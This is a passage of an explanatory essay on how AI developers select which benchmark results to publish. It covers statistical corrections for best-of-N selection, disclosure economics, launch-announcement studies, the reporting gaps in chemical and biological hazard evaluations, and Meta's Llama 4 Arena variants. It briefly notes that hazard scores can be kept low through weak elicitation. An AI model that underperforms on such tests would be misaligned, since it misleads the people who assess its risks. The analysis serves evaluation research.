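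Suppose the developer forecasts its lead on all ten benchmarks and runs only the three with the highest forecasts. If the forecasts and true leads are jointly normal, the expected published lead is the earlier 4.3 points multiplied by the correlation between them. Even a fairly poor forecast, with a correlation of 0.5, gives an average lead of 2.1 points to a model that is no better than its rival. A dated public promise to run those three benchmarks would stop the developer from swapping one out later, but it would not reduce this lead.

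The bias disappears if the forecast uses only public information. For example, if the developer relied only on its previous model's published scores, a reader can include them in her own analysis, and she then learns nothing more from the developer's choice.

### An unknown number of tests

The correction from 5 points to 0.7 depends on knowing that ten benchmarks were run. Readers rarely know how many were run. The table shows how to interpret the same three published leads for different numbers of tests run, again with a standard deviation of 4 points.

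| Benchmarks run | Average published lead if the models are equal | Estimate of μ from leads of 7, 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 5.9 | −1.2 |
| 50 | 7.6 | −3.2 |

With about thirteen or more benchmarks, leads of 7, 5 and 3 become evidence that the new model is slightly worse than its rival.

Readers can infer little from the published leads about how many benchmarks the developer ran. If we choose the best-fitting μ for each row, the likelihoods for 5, 10, 20 and 50 benchmarks all lie within a factor of about 1.2 of each other. Even the first row, with no selection, has about half the likelihood of the best one. A strong model tested on three benchmarks and a mediocre one tested on twenty produce much the same published leads, so readers need another source for the number of benchmarks run.

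A reader could reasonably give each possible number a prior probability and average over them, but her answer would then depend largely on what she already believed about the developer.

### A full table with a chosen headline

Now suppose the developer publishes all ten leads but puts only the top three in its headline. A reader can still average all ten. The headline tells her nothing more about the average lead, because she could have picked out the top three herself, so the selection factor is 1 for every value of μ.

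A claim about one headline benchmark is more contentious. Suppose the largest lead, 7 points, was in mathematics, and the reader wants to know the true lead there, apart from chance in which items were drawn. Senn (2008) discusses a paradox that Dawid raised about such cases. Frequentists generally accept that choosing a quantity after looking at the data affects the analysis. Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian's conclusion already uses all the data, so it is the same whether she chose the quantity before or after seeing them.

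The paradox is less strange than it sounds, because a Bayesian with a sensible prior will usually reduce a lead of 7 points anyway. Suppose real differences between benchmarks have a standard deviation of 3.2 points and item noise has one of 2.4, which combine to give the example's standard deviation of 4. Real differences then account for 64% of the variance. If the ten leads average 0.65 points, her best estimate for mathematics is 0.65 plus 64% of the remaining 6.35, or 4.7 points. She would reach the same estimate for mathematics if the developer had headlined a different benchmark. But if her prior treated the ten benchmarks as unrelated and allowed leads of any size, she would keep the full 7 points, and most people would say she had been misled by the luckiest of ten results.

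### What silence shows

The seven missing leads in the main example were informative because the reader knew they existed. Economists have studied how far this reasoning can go, mostly in cases where a seller knows more about a product than the buyers do.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague but can't lie, since the buyer can count the apples later and return the box. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they can infer that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what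 the seller told them, the seller does best to disclose the exact number.

This is the *unravelling* argument. With benchmarks, the developer with the best result publishes it, so readers know that every silent developer did worse. The developer with the second-best result then publishes to avoid being grouped with those below it, and this continues until only the developer with the worst result has nothing to gain from publishing. If the argument held in practice, readers could treat any missing score as a bad one, and nobody would need to require disclosure.

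Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has *N* pieces of data about his product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. He also stated that the result holds only if the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is much harder to check than a number on a label.

Milgrom then considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* pieces. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. With *N* = 10 and *k* = 3, she reasons exactly like the reader who includes *F*(3)⁷ in her likelihood. Choosing the best three does not mislead the buyer in this model, because she expects it and discounts for it. However, the model assumes that she knows *N*. Milgrom suggested treating *N* as random and impossible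 to verify, but did not explore that case.

### When nobody knows which tests ran

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why company managers withhold facts, such as their own earnings forecasts, that would cost the firm nothing to release. One of its explanations is that investors can't tell whether a manager has the information, so a manager who withholds bad news looks the same to them as one who has no news.

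To see how this works, take a single benchmark on which leads average zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. A reader thinks the developer ran it with probability *p*. If she sees no score, she makes some guess *v* about the lead. A developer that has a result publishes it if it is above *v* and otherwise keeps quiet. For her guess to be right on average, it has to equal the mean lead of all the silent developers, both those that never ran the test and those hiding a result below *v*:

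$$v=\frac{(1-p)\times 0+p\,P(X<v)\,E[X\mid X<v]}{(1-p)+p\,P(X<v)}$$

Here *X* is the lead, and the zero is the mean lead of a developer that never ran the test. Solving for *v* gives:

| Chance that the developer ran the test | How a reader should interpret silence | Share of results that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | a lead of −1.1 | 39% |
| 90% | a lead of −3.6 | 18% |
| 99% | a lead of −6.9 | 4% |

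As *p* approaches 1, the threshold keeps falling and the unravelling argument increasingly applies. When *p* is 50%, a missing score is only mildly bad news, so the developer can safely hide a disastrous result by not reporting it. A missing score is therefore more suspicious on a benchmark that every competitor reports than on an obscure one. The calculation assumes that readers have a good idea of *p* and think the problem through. If they overlook missing scores, the developer can hide more.

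Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) study a manager who may receive several pieces of news over time and who, before disclosing one, must consider what he might learn and want to disclose later. A developer partway through a set of benchmarks is in a similar position. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that uncertainty about the audience can also keep a sender quiet. Some customers want a model that refuses more medical questions and others want one that refuses fewer, so a developer may prefer not to publish its model's refusal rate, even if it is happy with it.

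Outsiders can occasionally detect a hidden result. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considers investors who learn bad news from another source. If the manager then releases information showing that things are better than they feared, he probably had it all along. A developer that responds to a poor independent score by publishing a better one the same day would likewise be suspected of having withheld it.

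### When a selected sample still informs

Selected results can be better evidence than random ones for a reader who knows the selection rule. In the main example, three leads drawn at random gave a standard error of 2.3 points, while the top three of ten gave 1.6 after the correction. The reader's estimate from the top three was about as precise as one from six random leads, because she also learned that the other seven fell below 3.

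Di Tillio and colleagues work out when this happens. In the simplest case, the reader sees one lead. A lead drawn at random has a standard deviation of 4 points around μ. The largest of ten leads is 6.2 points too high on average, but the reader can subtract that, leaving a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. For the largest of a hundred, the standard deviation is 1.7 points. A normal distribution has few extreme values, so the largest results bunch together.

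If the leads had the same standard deviation but followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the largest of ten would have a standard deviation of 5 points and selection would harm the reader. The *Gumbel* distribution is the boundary case, because taking the maximum shifts the result upwards without changing its spread.

Di Tillio and colleagues also show that, in this single-result setting, picking the best result and picking the worst can't both be worse for the reader than a random draw. If two results are drawn and a coin toss decides whether she sees the higher or the lower one, then without being told which it is, she is in the same position as with a random draw. Telling her can only help, so the two kinds of selection are, on average, at least as good for her as a random draw.

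In the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, a candidate draws two subjects at random and chooses one to be examined on. The jury knows that the choice was between two and can judge the performance accordingly. A reader of benchmark scores usually doesn't know how many results the developer chose from. If she corrects the largest lead as if it were the best of ten when it was the best of twenty, her estimate will be 1.3 points too high on average.

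In theory, a buyer can sometimes work out how many benchmarks the developer ran. Di Tillio and colleagues analyse a sender who privately chooses how many results to collect, at a cost the reader knows. The reader can infer how many would be worth collecting and discount accordingly, so part of the sender's extra effort is wasted. When collecting results costs little enough and the noise is normally distributed, the reader can even do better with one selected result than by paying for random ones herself. But a buyer looking at a launch page would have to know what each run costs the developer and how much a better score is worth to it, which is a lot to expect.

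Di Tillio and colleagues find that, with normal noise, publishing the best of a known number of results helps the reader, but *truncation*, publishing only results above a fixed bar, harms her. Suppose a developer publishes a lead only if it is positive. When the two models are about equal, a one-point rise in the true mean lead raises the average published lead by only 0.36 points, because many of the results that would have shown the difference were below zero and so went unpublished. Even if the reader knew the rule exactly, she would need almost three such leads to learn as much as from one drawn at random.

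## What developers chose to publish at launch

In the invented example, the reader could correct the published leads because she knew the developer had run ten benchmarks. Companies rarely disclose how many they ran. Outsiders can still compare many launches to see which benchmarks each developer chose to show.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied which benchmarks eleven developers mentioned when they launched models in 2025. The researchers chose developers that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, and that Stanford University's AI Index listed for notable models. The eleven were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They released 139 models that year. For each one, the researchers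 read the main launch announcement and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They found 231 benchmarks in total, though 27 of the releases mentioned none.

The Benchmarking-Cultures-25 dataset covers only press releases and company blog posts. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, because they wanted to study how companies advertise their models to the public. A benchmark missing from the dataset may therefore appear in the model card, in which case the developer published the result but left it out of the announcement.

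The researchers also merged different versions of a benchmark unless the test itself worked differently. HumanEval, a coding test, counts as one benchmark however many attempts the model had. The dataset can therefore show which benchmarks a developer chose, but not whether it chose a favourable set-up for them. The dataset also covers only one year, so it can't show whether developers have become more selective.

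### Few benchmarks in common

Most of the 231 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of a single developer.

| Number | Benchmarks highlighted by this many developers | Benchmarks highlighted in this many releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 6 or more | 7.3% | 21.2% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.)

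So 146 benchmarks can't be used to compare one developer's announcements with another's, and 89 can't even be used to compare two releases. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. MMMLU, ranked tenth, appeared in 24.5%, and HMMT 2025, ranked fifteenth, appeared in 16.0%. If announcements included benchmarks independently at these rates, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and MMMLU about 6% of the time.

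People mostly use benchmarks to compare models. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. The interviewees were comfortable treating scores as a sign of which model was better, but those working on products and policy often found them inadequate for a final decision. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score didn't guarantee deployment.

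The choice of benchmarks also varied by region. To rank benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers that highlighted each one by the number of releases that did so, then took the square root. This stops a company with many releases from dominating the ranking. GPQA Diamond came first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. MMMU, which asks questions about images, came second in the West and thirtieth in China. Part of that gap could reflect which products companies sell, since a text-only model can't be tested on images.

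The announcements have few benchmarks in common, which also makes a missing score harder to interpret. Even the most popular benchmark is missing from more than half of the announcements, so its absence from one of them gives a reader little reason for suspicion.

### New benchmarks and changing labels

Developers also took up new benchmarks quickly. Of the benchmarks they highlighted in 2025, 71.9% had come out within the previous three years and 28.1% in 2025 itself. The 2025 releases included all twelve benchmarks for strategic planning, in which a model works out and carries out the steps towards a goal, and seven of the thirteen that test how a model uses software tools. As the year went on, developers highlighted planning and tool use more often in their announcements, and mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often.

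Baack and colleagues measured a benchmark's adoption by counting the announcements that had highlighted it since its release. They rank SWE-bench Verified first among benchmarks published in 2025, followed by Humanity's Last Exam. But Ho and colleagues date SWE-bench Verified to August 2024, so it had more time to be highlighted than benchmarks released in 2025.

Developers have a good reason to replace old benchmarks, since a score near 100% gives little information about how capable a model is. But a new benchmark usually has few earlier results, so it is harder to compare the model with its rivals or predecessors. Some developers also write the tests themselves. In 36 cases, a developer highlighted its model's score on a benchmark that it had wholly or partly created, and ten of these benchmarks came from OpenAI. A company may write a test because nobody else has measured the skill it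 cares about, but its private knowledge of the model can also bias its choice of test.

Developers sometimes cited a benchmark in launch announcements after its faults were known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in launch announcements came after that. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the test, so the errors found would affect a fairly small part of the total score.

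Developers also listed the same benchmark under different headings. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding ability, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba variously listed it under instructions, "post-training" or "text". Some of the remaining announcements may have given it no label, since the dataset allows blanks.

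The heading a developer puts above a score changes what the score is supposed to show. A developer that lists a LiveCodeBench score under "Reasoning" is presenting it as evidence about something much broader than programming. The developer could also choose the heading after seeing the score, and readers couldn't correct for that even if they knew exactly how many benchmarks the developer had run.

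### Selection without proof of hiding

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers now use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measurements than as a flexible way to tell a story of progress. Their counts show that developers choose which benchmarks to highlight and that this makes comparison difficult, but they don't show that developers hid bad results.

Whether the published scores resemble a random draw or a favorable selection depends on why the other benchmarks are missing. A developer may have skipped a test because it was expensive, because its model already scored 98% on the previous version, or because its customers don't need the skill. It could have any of these reasons without having seen a disappointing score. A developer that drew its benchmarks by lottery could leave the same gaps as one that ran 50 tests and published its ten best.

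Critics often accuse developers of reporting only the benchmarks that favour their models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists selective reporting among the main flaws of current practice, and argues that developers can create an illusion of all-round ability by highlighting favourable tasks. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how often this happens. Measuring that requires knowing how models perform on the benchmarks that developers leave out.

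### Epoch's test for selective reporting

Ho and colleagues have some of this information, because Epoch AI collects results from outside sources and runs some benchmarks itself. They asked whether models look more capable on benchmarks that AI companies report than on ones they don't.

The researchers first divided the benchmarks into reported and unreported ones. A benchmark counts as reported if at least one of eight companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) has ever published a score on it for one of its own models. The researchers call these benchmarks "optimized-for". Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so they kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had results for the most models.

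They then estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group, using their formula relating a model's score to its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The two estimates need a common scale, so they put one benchmark, the *anchor*, in both groups. They repeated the comparison with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results.

Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so this difference equals two to three months of progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it would add about 3 percentage points to a score of about 50%.

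To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each anchor and recalculated the gap each time. The *p*-value is the share of these splits that gave a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22. They therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or report scores strategically. Google DeepMind, one of the eight companies, funded the study and employs two of its authors.

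### What the test could have missed

A non-significant result is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected a gap large enough to matter. The paper gives no figure for this, but its *p*-values allow a rough estimate. If the gaps from random splits follow a normal distribution around zero, a gap of 0.12 with a *p*-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 0.098 units for a two-sided test and 0.155 for a one-sided test. The paper doesn't specify which it used. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gap would have to be about

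$$(1.96+0.84)\times 0.098\approx 0.27\qquad\text{or}\qquad(1.64+0.84)\times 0.155\approx 0.39$$

units. That is six to eight months of progress, or about 7 to 10 percentage points for a model near 50%. The ten most capable models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other. The test could therefore easily have missed an advantage large enough to change which of them came first.

Even this estimate is generous, because the method can at most detect gains that some models made and others didn't. Suppose every company trained for the reported benchmarks, and every model gained 0.5 units on them. In the formula, a score depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, so raising every capability by 0.5 has the same effect as lowering every difficulty by 0.5. Because the fit estimates the difficulty of every benchmark except the anchor, its estimates for the reported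 benchmarks would be too low, and the estimated capabilities would be the same in both groups.

The study's classification of benchmarks also makes it a poor test for hidden scores. Suppose one company publishes its good result on benchmark A and withholds a bad one on B, while a competitor does the reverse. Both benchmarks then count as reported, so neither company's selection would produce a gap between reported and unreported benchmarks. This is true even though Epoch's data may contain the withheld results, since Epoch runs some benchmarks itself, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. So many benchmarks were highlighted by only one developer that this kind of selection could be common without the test detecting it.

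It also covers few of the benchmarks that developers highlight most. According to the release dates in the paper, the nine reported benchmarks are Aider Polyglot, Cybench, FrontierMath, LiveBench, OSWorld, OTIS Mock AIME, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and VideoMME. Only SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot are among the fifteen most popular launch benchmarks of 2025. GPQA Diamond came out in 2023, so the date limit excluded it.

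The result is still some evidence against a very large effect, because Ho and colleagues would probably have found a bigger gap if the leading companies had trained heavily for their favourite benchmarks and others had not. But the result gives little information about whether any particular launch table leaves out bad results.

### How much selection could achieve

To find out how much a developer could deliberately mislead readers by choosing which results to report, researchers need complete results, including those the developer would leave out. They have such results in time-series forecasting, where methods predict the next values of quantities such as electricity use or tourist numbers.

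In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran seven classical statistical methods and six deep learning methods on a collection of standard datasets. For each method, they looked for the datasets on which it ranked highest. By choosing four datasets, a typical number in this field, they could make six of the 13 methods (46%) come first and ten (77%) place in the top three.

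The paper's text mentions 13 datasets, but its table lists 14. A researcher with results on all 14 could accurately report any of 1,001 different sets of four.

Reporting more datasets helped, but slowly. With three well-chosen datasets, 54% of the methods could come first and 92% could reach the top three. With six, 77% could still reach the top three, although the risk of naming the wrong method as the best was about 40% lower than with three. The deep-learning method Informer ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet could come first on five well-chosen ones. TCN, another deep-learning method with an equally wide range, could do so on six. The classical method ETS ranked much more consistently, and tied with the deep-learning method NHITS for the best median rank across all the datasets.

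These percentages are upper limits for this collection, because they describe what a researcher could do after seeing every result. The study doesn't claim that anyone did this. No choice of four datasets could put the remaining seven methods first, so a win on four selected datasets rules out some poor methods, but it is weak evidence that a method is the best overall.

The figures may not carry over to language models. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning tend to rank language models in much the same order, so a weak model has fewer chances to come first. But developers can choose from hundreds of benchmarks rather than 14 datasets, and can also choose the set-up and the rival models.

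*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large public collection of datasets for classifying time series, gives a more extreme example. It invents a method that deletes the first quarter of every series before measuring how similar two series are. This is an obviously bad idea, and results on the whole archive confirm that. But on twenty datasets chosen for the purpose, the method beat the standard one every time. The paper points out that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether researchers chose their datasets before computing any results or afterwards, to flatter the method. It cites a real study that used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets, and says there is no way to determine whether they were cherry-picked.

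### When a low score is the welcome one

All these examples assume the developer wants a high score. The launch announcements of 2025 highlighted no benchmarks for social bias or for resistance to *prompt injection*, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Companies usually put safety results in a separate model report, also called a model card or system card. Some tests in these reports measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a developer that wants to release its model may hope for a low score on those tests.

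A developer that withheld high scores would bias the published results downwards. It can also get a low score without withholding anything, by making little effort to bring out what the model can do. As with the search for good prompts, a failure is strong evidence of inability only if the evaluator tried hard to make the model succeed.

To judge a hazard score, then, readers need to know how the developer tested the model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 for this information: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist they and others published that summer, after the reports came out. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though some apply only to certain kinds of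 test. The criteria cover how the test relates to a real threat, how it was built and marked, how the developer ran the model, how the model and a comparison group performed, and how the developer reached its conclusion.

Their summary scores the reports on 23 criteria. At least one report gave some of the required information for 16 of these, and at least one gave all or most of it for eight. But individual reports usually met far fewer criteria than the reports did together. For their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report five of 19.

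No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues discuss three of these criteria at length and suggest possible reasons for the gaps and ways to fill them.

| Missing from all three reports | Possible reason for leaving it out | Suggested solution |
|---|---|---|
| An example question from the test | It could reveal dangerous information or end up in training data | Publish one example, with details such as the name of the pathogen removed |
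| Full details of the prompts, tools and computing budget | They could help attackers or have commercial value | Show them to an independent body, which then vouches publicly for the method |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | The company weighs all its evidence together and finds it hard to fix rules in advance | Publish in advance what would suggest a higher risk, without making it binding |

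The reasons in the middle column are the researchers' own suggestions, and the companies may not have thought to include these details. Some of the reasons are good. For example, a published method for getting the best biological advice out of a model would help people who want to do harm. STREAM allows for this by counting a sensitive detail as reported if a third party has confirmed it. Several developers also share more with government bodies than they publish, so someone outside the company may still have checked details that are missing from a public report.

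Thresholds set in advance are the most directly relevant to selection. If a company decides what counts as a worrying result only after seeing its results, it can always set the threshold just above them. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI uses thresholds internally. Neither explained what combination of results would have changed its overall conclusion.

### Three scores that needed more context

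Missing details could considerably change how readers understood a score. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons isn't quite fair, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

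The o3 report shows the effect of the answer format. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test tests knowledge of how to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used an early version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at this than the older model. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

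SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, the two versions contain slightly different questions, and OpenAI stated which format it used, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the format to hide an improvement. More likely, the easier format could no longer distinguish between the two models. On another test, ProtocolQA, OpenAI replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions and explained the change clearly.

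The Claude report includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gives no example question. Readers can't tell whether the questions require simple facts or detailed planning, so it's hard to connect the score with any real danger. With so few questions, the score is also imprecise. If a model gets half of them right, and we treat them as a random sample of similar questions, the standard error is 8.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 67%.

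Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, and chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available. Other companies had published too little to assess or no report, so practice across the industry was probably worse. The ratings required some judgement, though the researchers let each company comment on them before publication. The study covers only a few months of 2025, and newer reports may be more complete.

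STREAM is also limited as a check on selection because its checklist assesses how well a report describes the tests it includes, but has no item for tests the developer ran and left out. A report could meet every criterion and still omit the test on which the model looked most dangerous.

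## Llama 4 and private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders could count the benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025, but they rarely saw the results developers withheld. Meta's launch of Llama 4 that April is a partial exception. Its most striking score came from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and researchers recorded many of the unreleased versions Meta had tested there beforehand.

The selection also differed from the invented example, in which a developer had one model and chose among ten benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, the test stays the same and the developer chooses among versions of its model. It is harder to say what is wrong with this, because choosing a better version may give customers a better product, whereas choosing a favourable benchmark doesn't change the model.

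### The launch

Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It published their *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so anyone could download and run the models. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), compared Maverick favourably with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a range of benchmarks. It also mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena is the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena.

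According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, the score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o. A freely available model seemed to have almost caught up with the best commercial one.

But people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that many users had found that Maverick behaved drastically differently on the Arena than elsewhere, even with the instructions Meta recommended. He criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

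LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for public review and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It also said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd by 12 April, but scores on the leaderboard often differ only marginally, so 30 places can be a smaller gap in quality than it sounds.

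### What Meta admitted and what it denied

Critics accused Meta of several things at once, and the evidence for them varies.

The score of 1417 came from a version Meta hadn't released. The launch post called this version experimental, but a reader could easily miss what that meant. All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance* quotes a Meta spokesperson, who told TechCrunch that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LM Arena".

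Some critics also suspected that Meta had trained its models on benchmark questions. That would be a different fault, because it could also inflate the released model's scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied it. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Al-Dahle blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' trouble in reproducing the results. The drop to 32nd place doesn't show whether Meta trained on test questions, since the two versions would have scored differently on the Arena either way.

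In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, lent support to the accusations. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This goes further than Meta's admission about one leaderboard, but the quote doesn't specify which benchmarks he meant or how many versions the team used.

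LeCun may not have seen this happen himself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. His account is still significant because he was so senior. It is also compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can use a different version for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions.

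Outside tests of the released model provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It was therefore a fairly strong model at launch, but the ranking doesn't show which version produced any particular score that Meta published. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, recommends interpreting the claimed score of 1417 separately from the benchmark tables in Meta's model card.

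### A table built from several versions

To see why LeCun's accusation matters, suppose a developer has three versions of a model, each tuned for a different purpose. The developer tests them thoroughly enough that we can ignore chance, then publishes the best score on each benchmark under a single model name.

| Version | Chat | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for chat | 80 | 55 | 60 | 65.0 |
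| Tuned for coding | 62 | 74 | 65 | 67.0 |
| Tuned for mathematics | 60 | 63 | 78 | 67.0 |
| Published table | 80 | 74 | 78 | 77.3 |

All three published scores are accurate, but no single version earned all three. A customer who chooses this model for its all-round ability will get a version that averages 67 at best. The published average is always at least as high as the best version's, and it is higher unless one version matches or beats the others in every column.

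In the earlier example of ten benchmarks, a reader could correct the published scores because they all described the same model. Here there is no true average to estimate, because no single version of the model produced all the scores in the table. Each score is evidence only about the version tested, so a customer could rely on it only if the developer said which version that was and the customer could get it.

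A version tuned to please people in conversation may well be worse at something else. Meta said in its launch post that balancing image and text input, reasoning and conversation was the biggest challenge in the later stages of training Maverick. It also warned that relying too heavily on two common training methods can lower accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

### From votes to scores

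On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model *i* a strength β and assumes that it beats model *j* with probability

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The published scores are the strengths that best fit the votes, multiplied by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and shifted by a constant. People often call these Elo scores, after the chess rating system that the Arena used at first. Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 17 points means winning 52% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

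The number of votes determines how precise a score is. If a model with *n* votes has faced opponents of about its own strength, and their scores are well established, the standard error of its β is 2/√*n*. On the published scale that is

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt n}$$

or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. A 95% interval then extends about 12 points to either side.

This interval assumes that the votes are a representative sample of the model's performance. It doesn't account for a developer collecting votes on many versions and publishing the score of the luckiest one.

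### Twenty-seven private variants

Researchers from Cohere, which develops language models, and several universities and research institutes investigated how often this could happen. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), appeared a few weeks after the Llama 4 launch. It describes how developers tested unreleased models on the Arena under code names. A developer could test many *variants* this way and later withdraw any it didn't want to publish.

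The researchers looked for private variants by running 5,864 comparisons on the Arena between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard, bringing Meta's total to 43.

The count is approximate because it relies on the models' replies about who developed them, and two of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on a single reply each. Another 14 private models gave no reply that identified their developers. The researchers also happened to collect their data just before Meta's launch, so companies that launched models at other times may have tested more than the researchers counted.

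The researchers had no access to the private variants' final scores. The count of 27 names therefore shows that Meta had many chances to select a high score, but not that it chose the experimental version because of its Arena score. Some of the names could have belonged to identical models.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Publishing only the highest of *N* scores is called *best-of-N* selection. Suppose each variant's score is an independent draw from the same distribution with mean μ, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that a score falls at or below *x*. The highest score is at or below *x* only if all *N* are, which has probability *F*(*x*)ᴺ. The average gain from publishing the highest is

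$$E[\max]-\mu=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-F(x)^N\big)\,dx$$

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller, so the gain is positive whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary.

The gain depends on how much the scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 1.54 for the highest of ten, about 2.0 for the highest of 27 and about 2.25 for the highest of 50.

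If the variants are identical, only the luck of the votes makes their scores differ. With 3,000 votes each, the standard deviation is 6.3 points, so the best of 27 would score about 13 points too high. For reference, Singh and colleagues use an approximation that also shows how the gain changes with the number of votes:

$$\text{gain from noise}\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln N}=491\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

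Four times as many votes would halve the gain. The approximation runs high, though, and gives 16 points for 27 variants instead of 13.

### A simulation and two live trials

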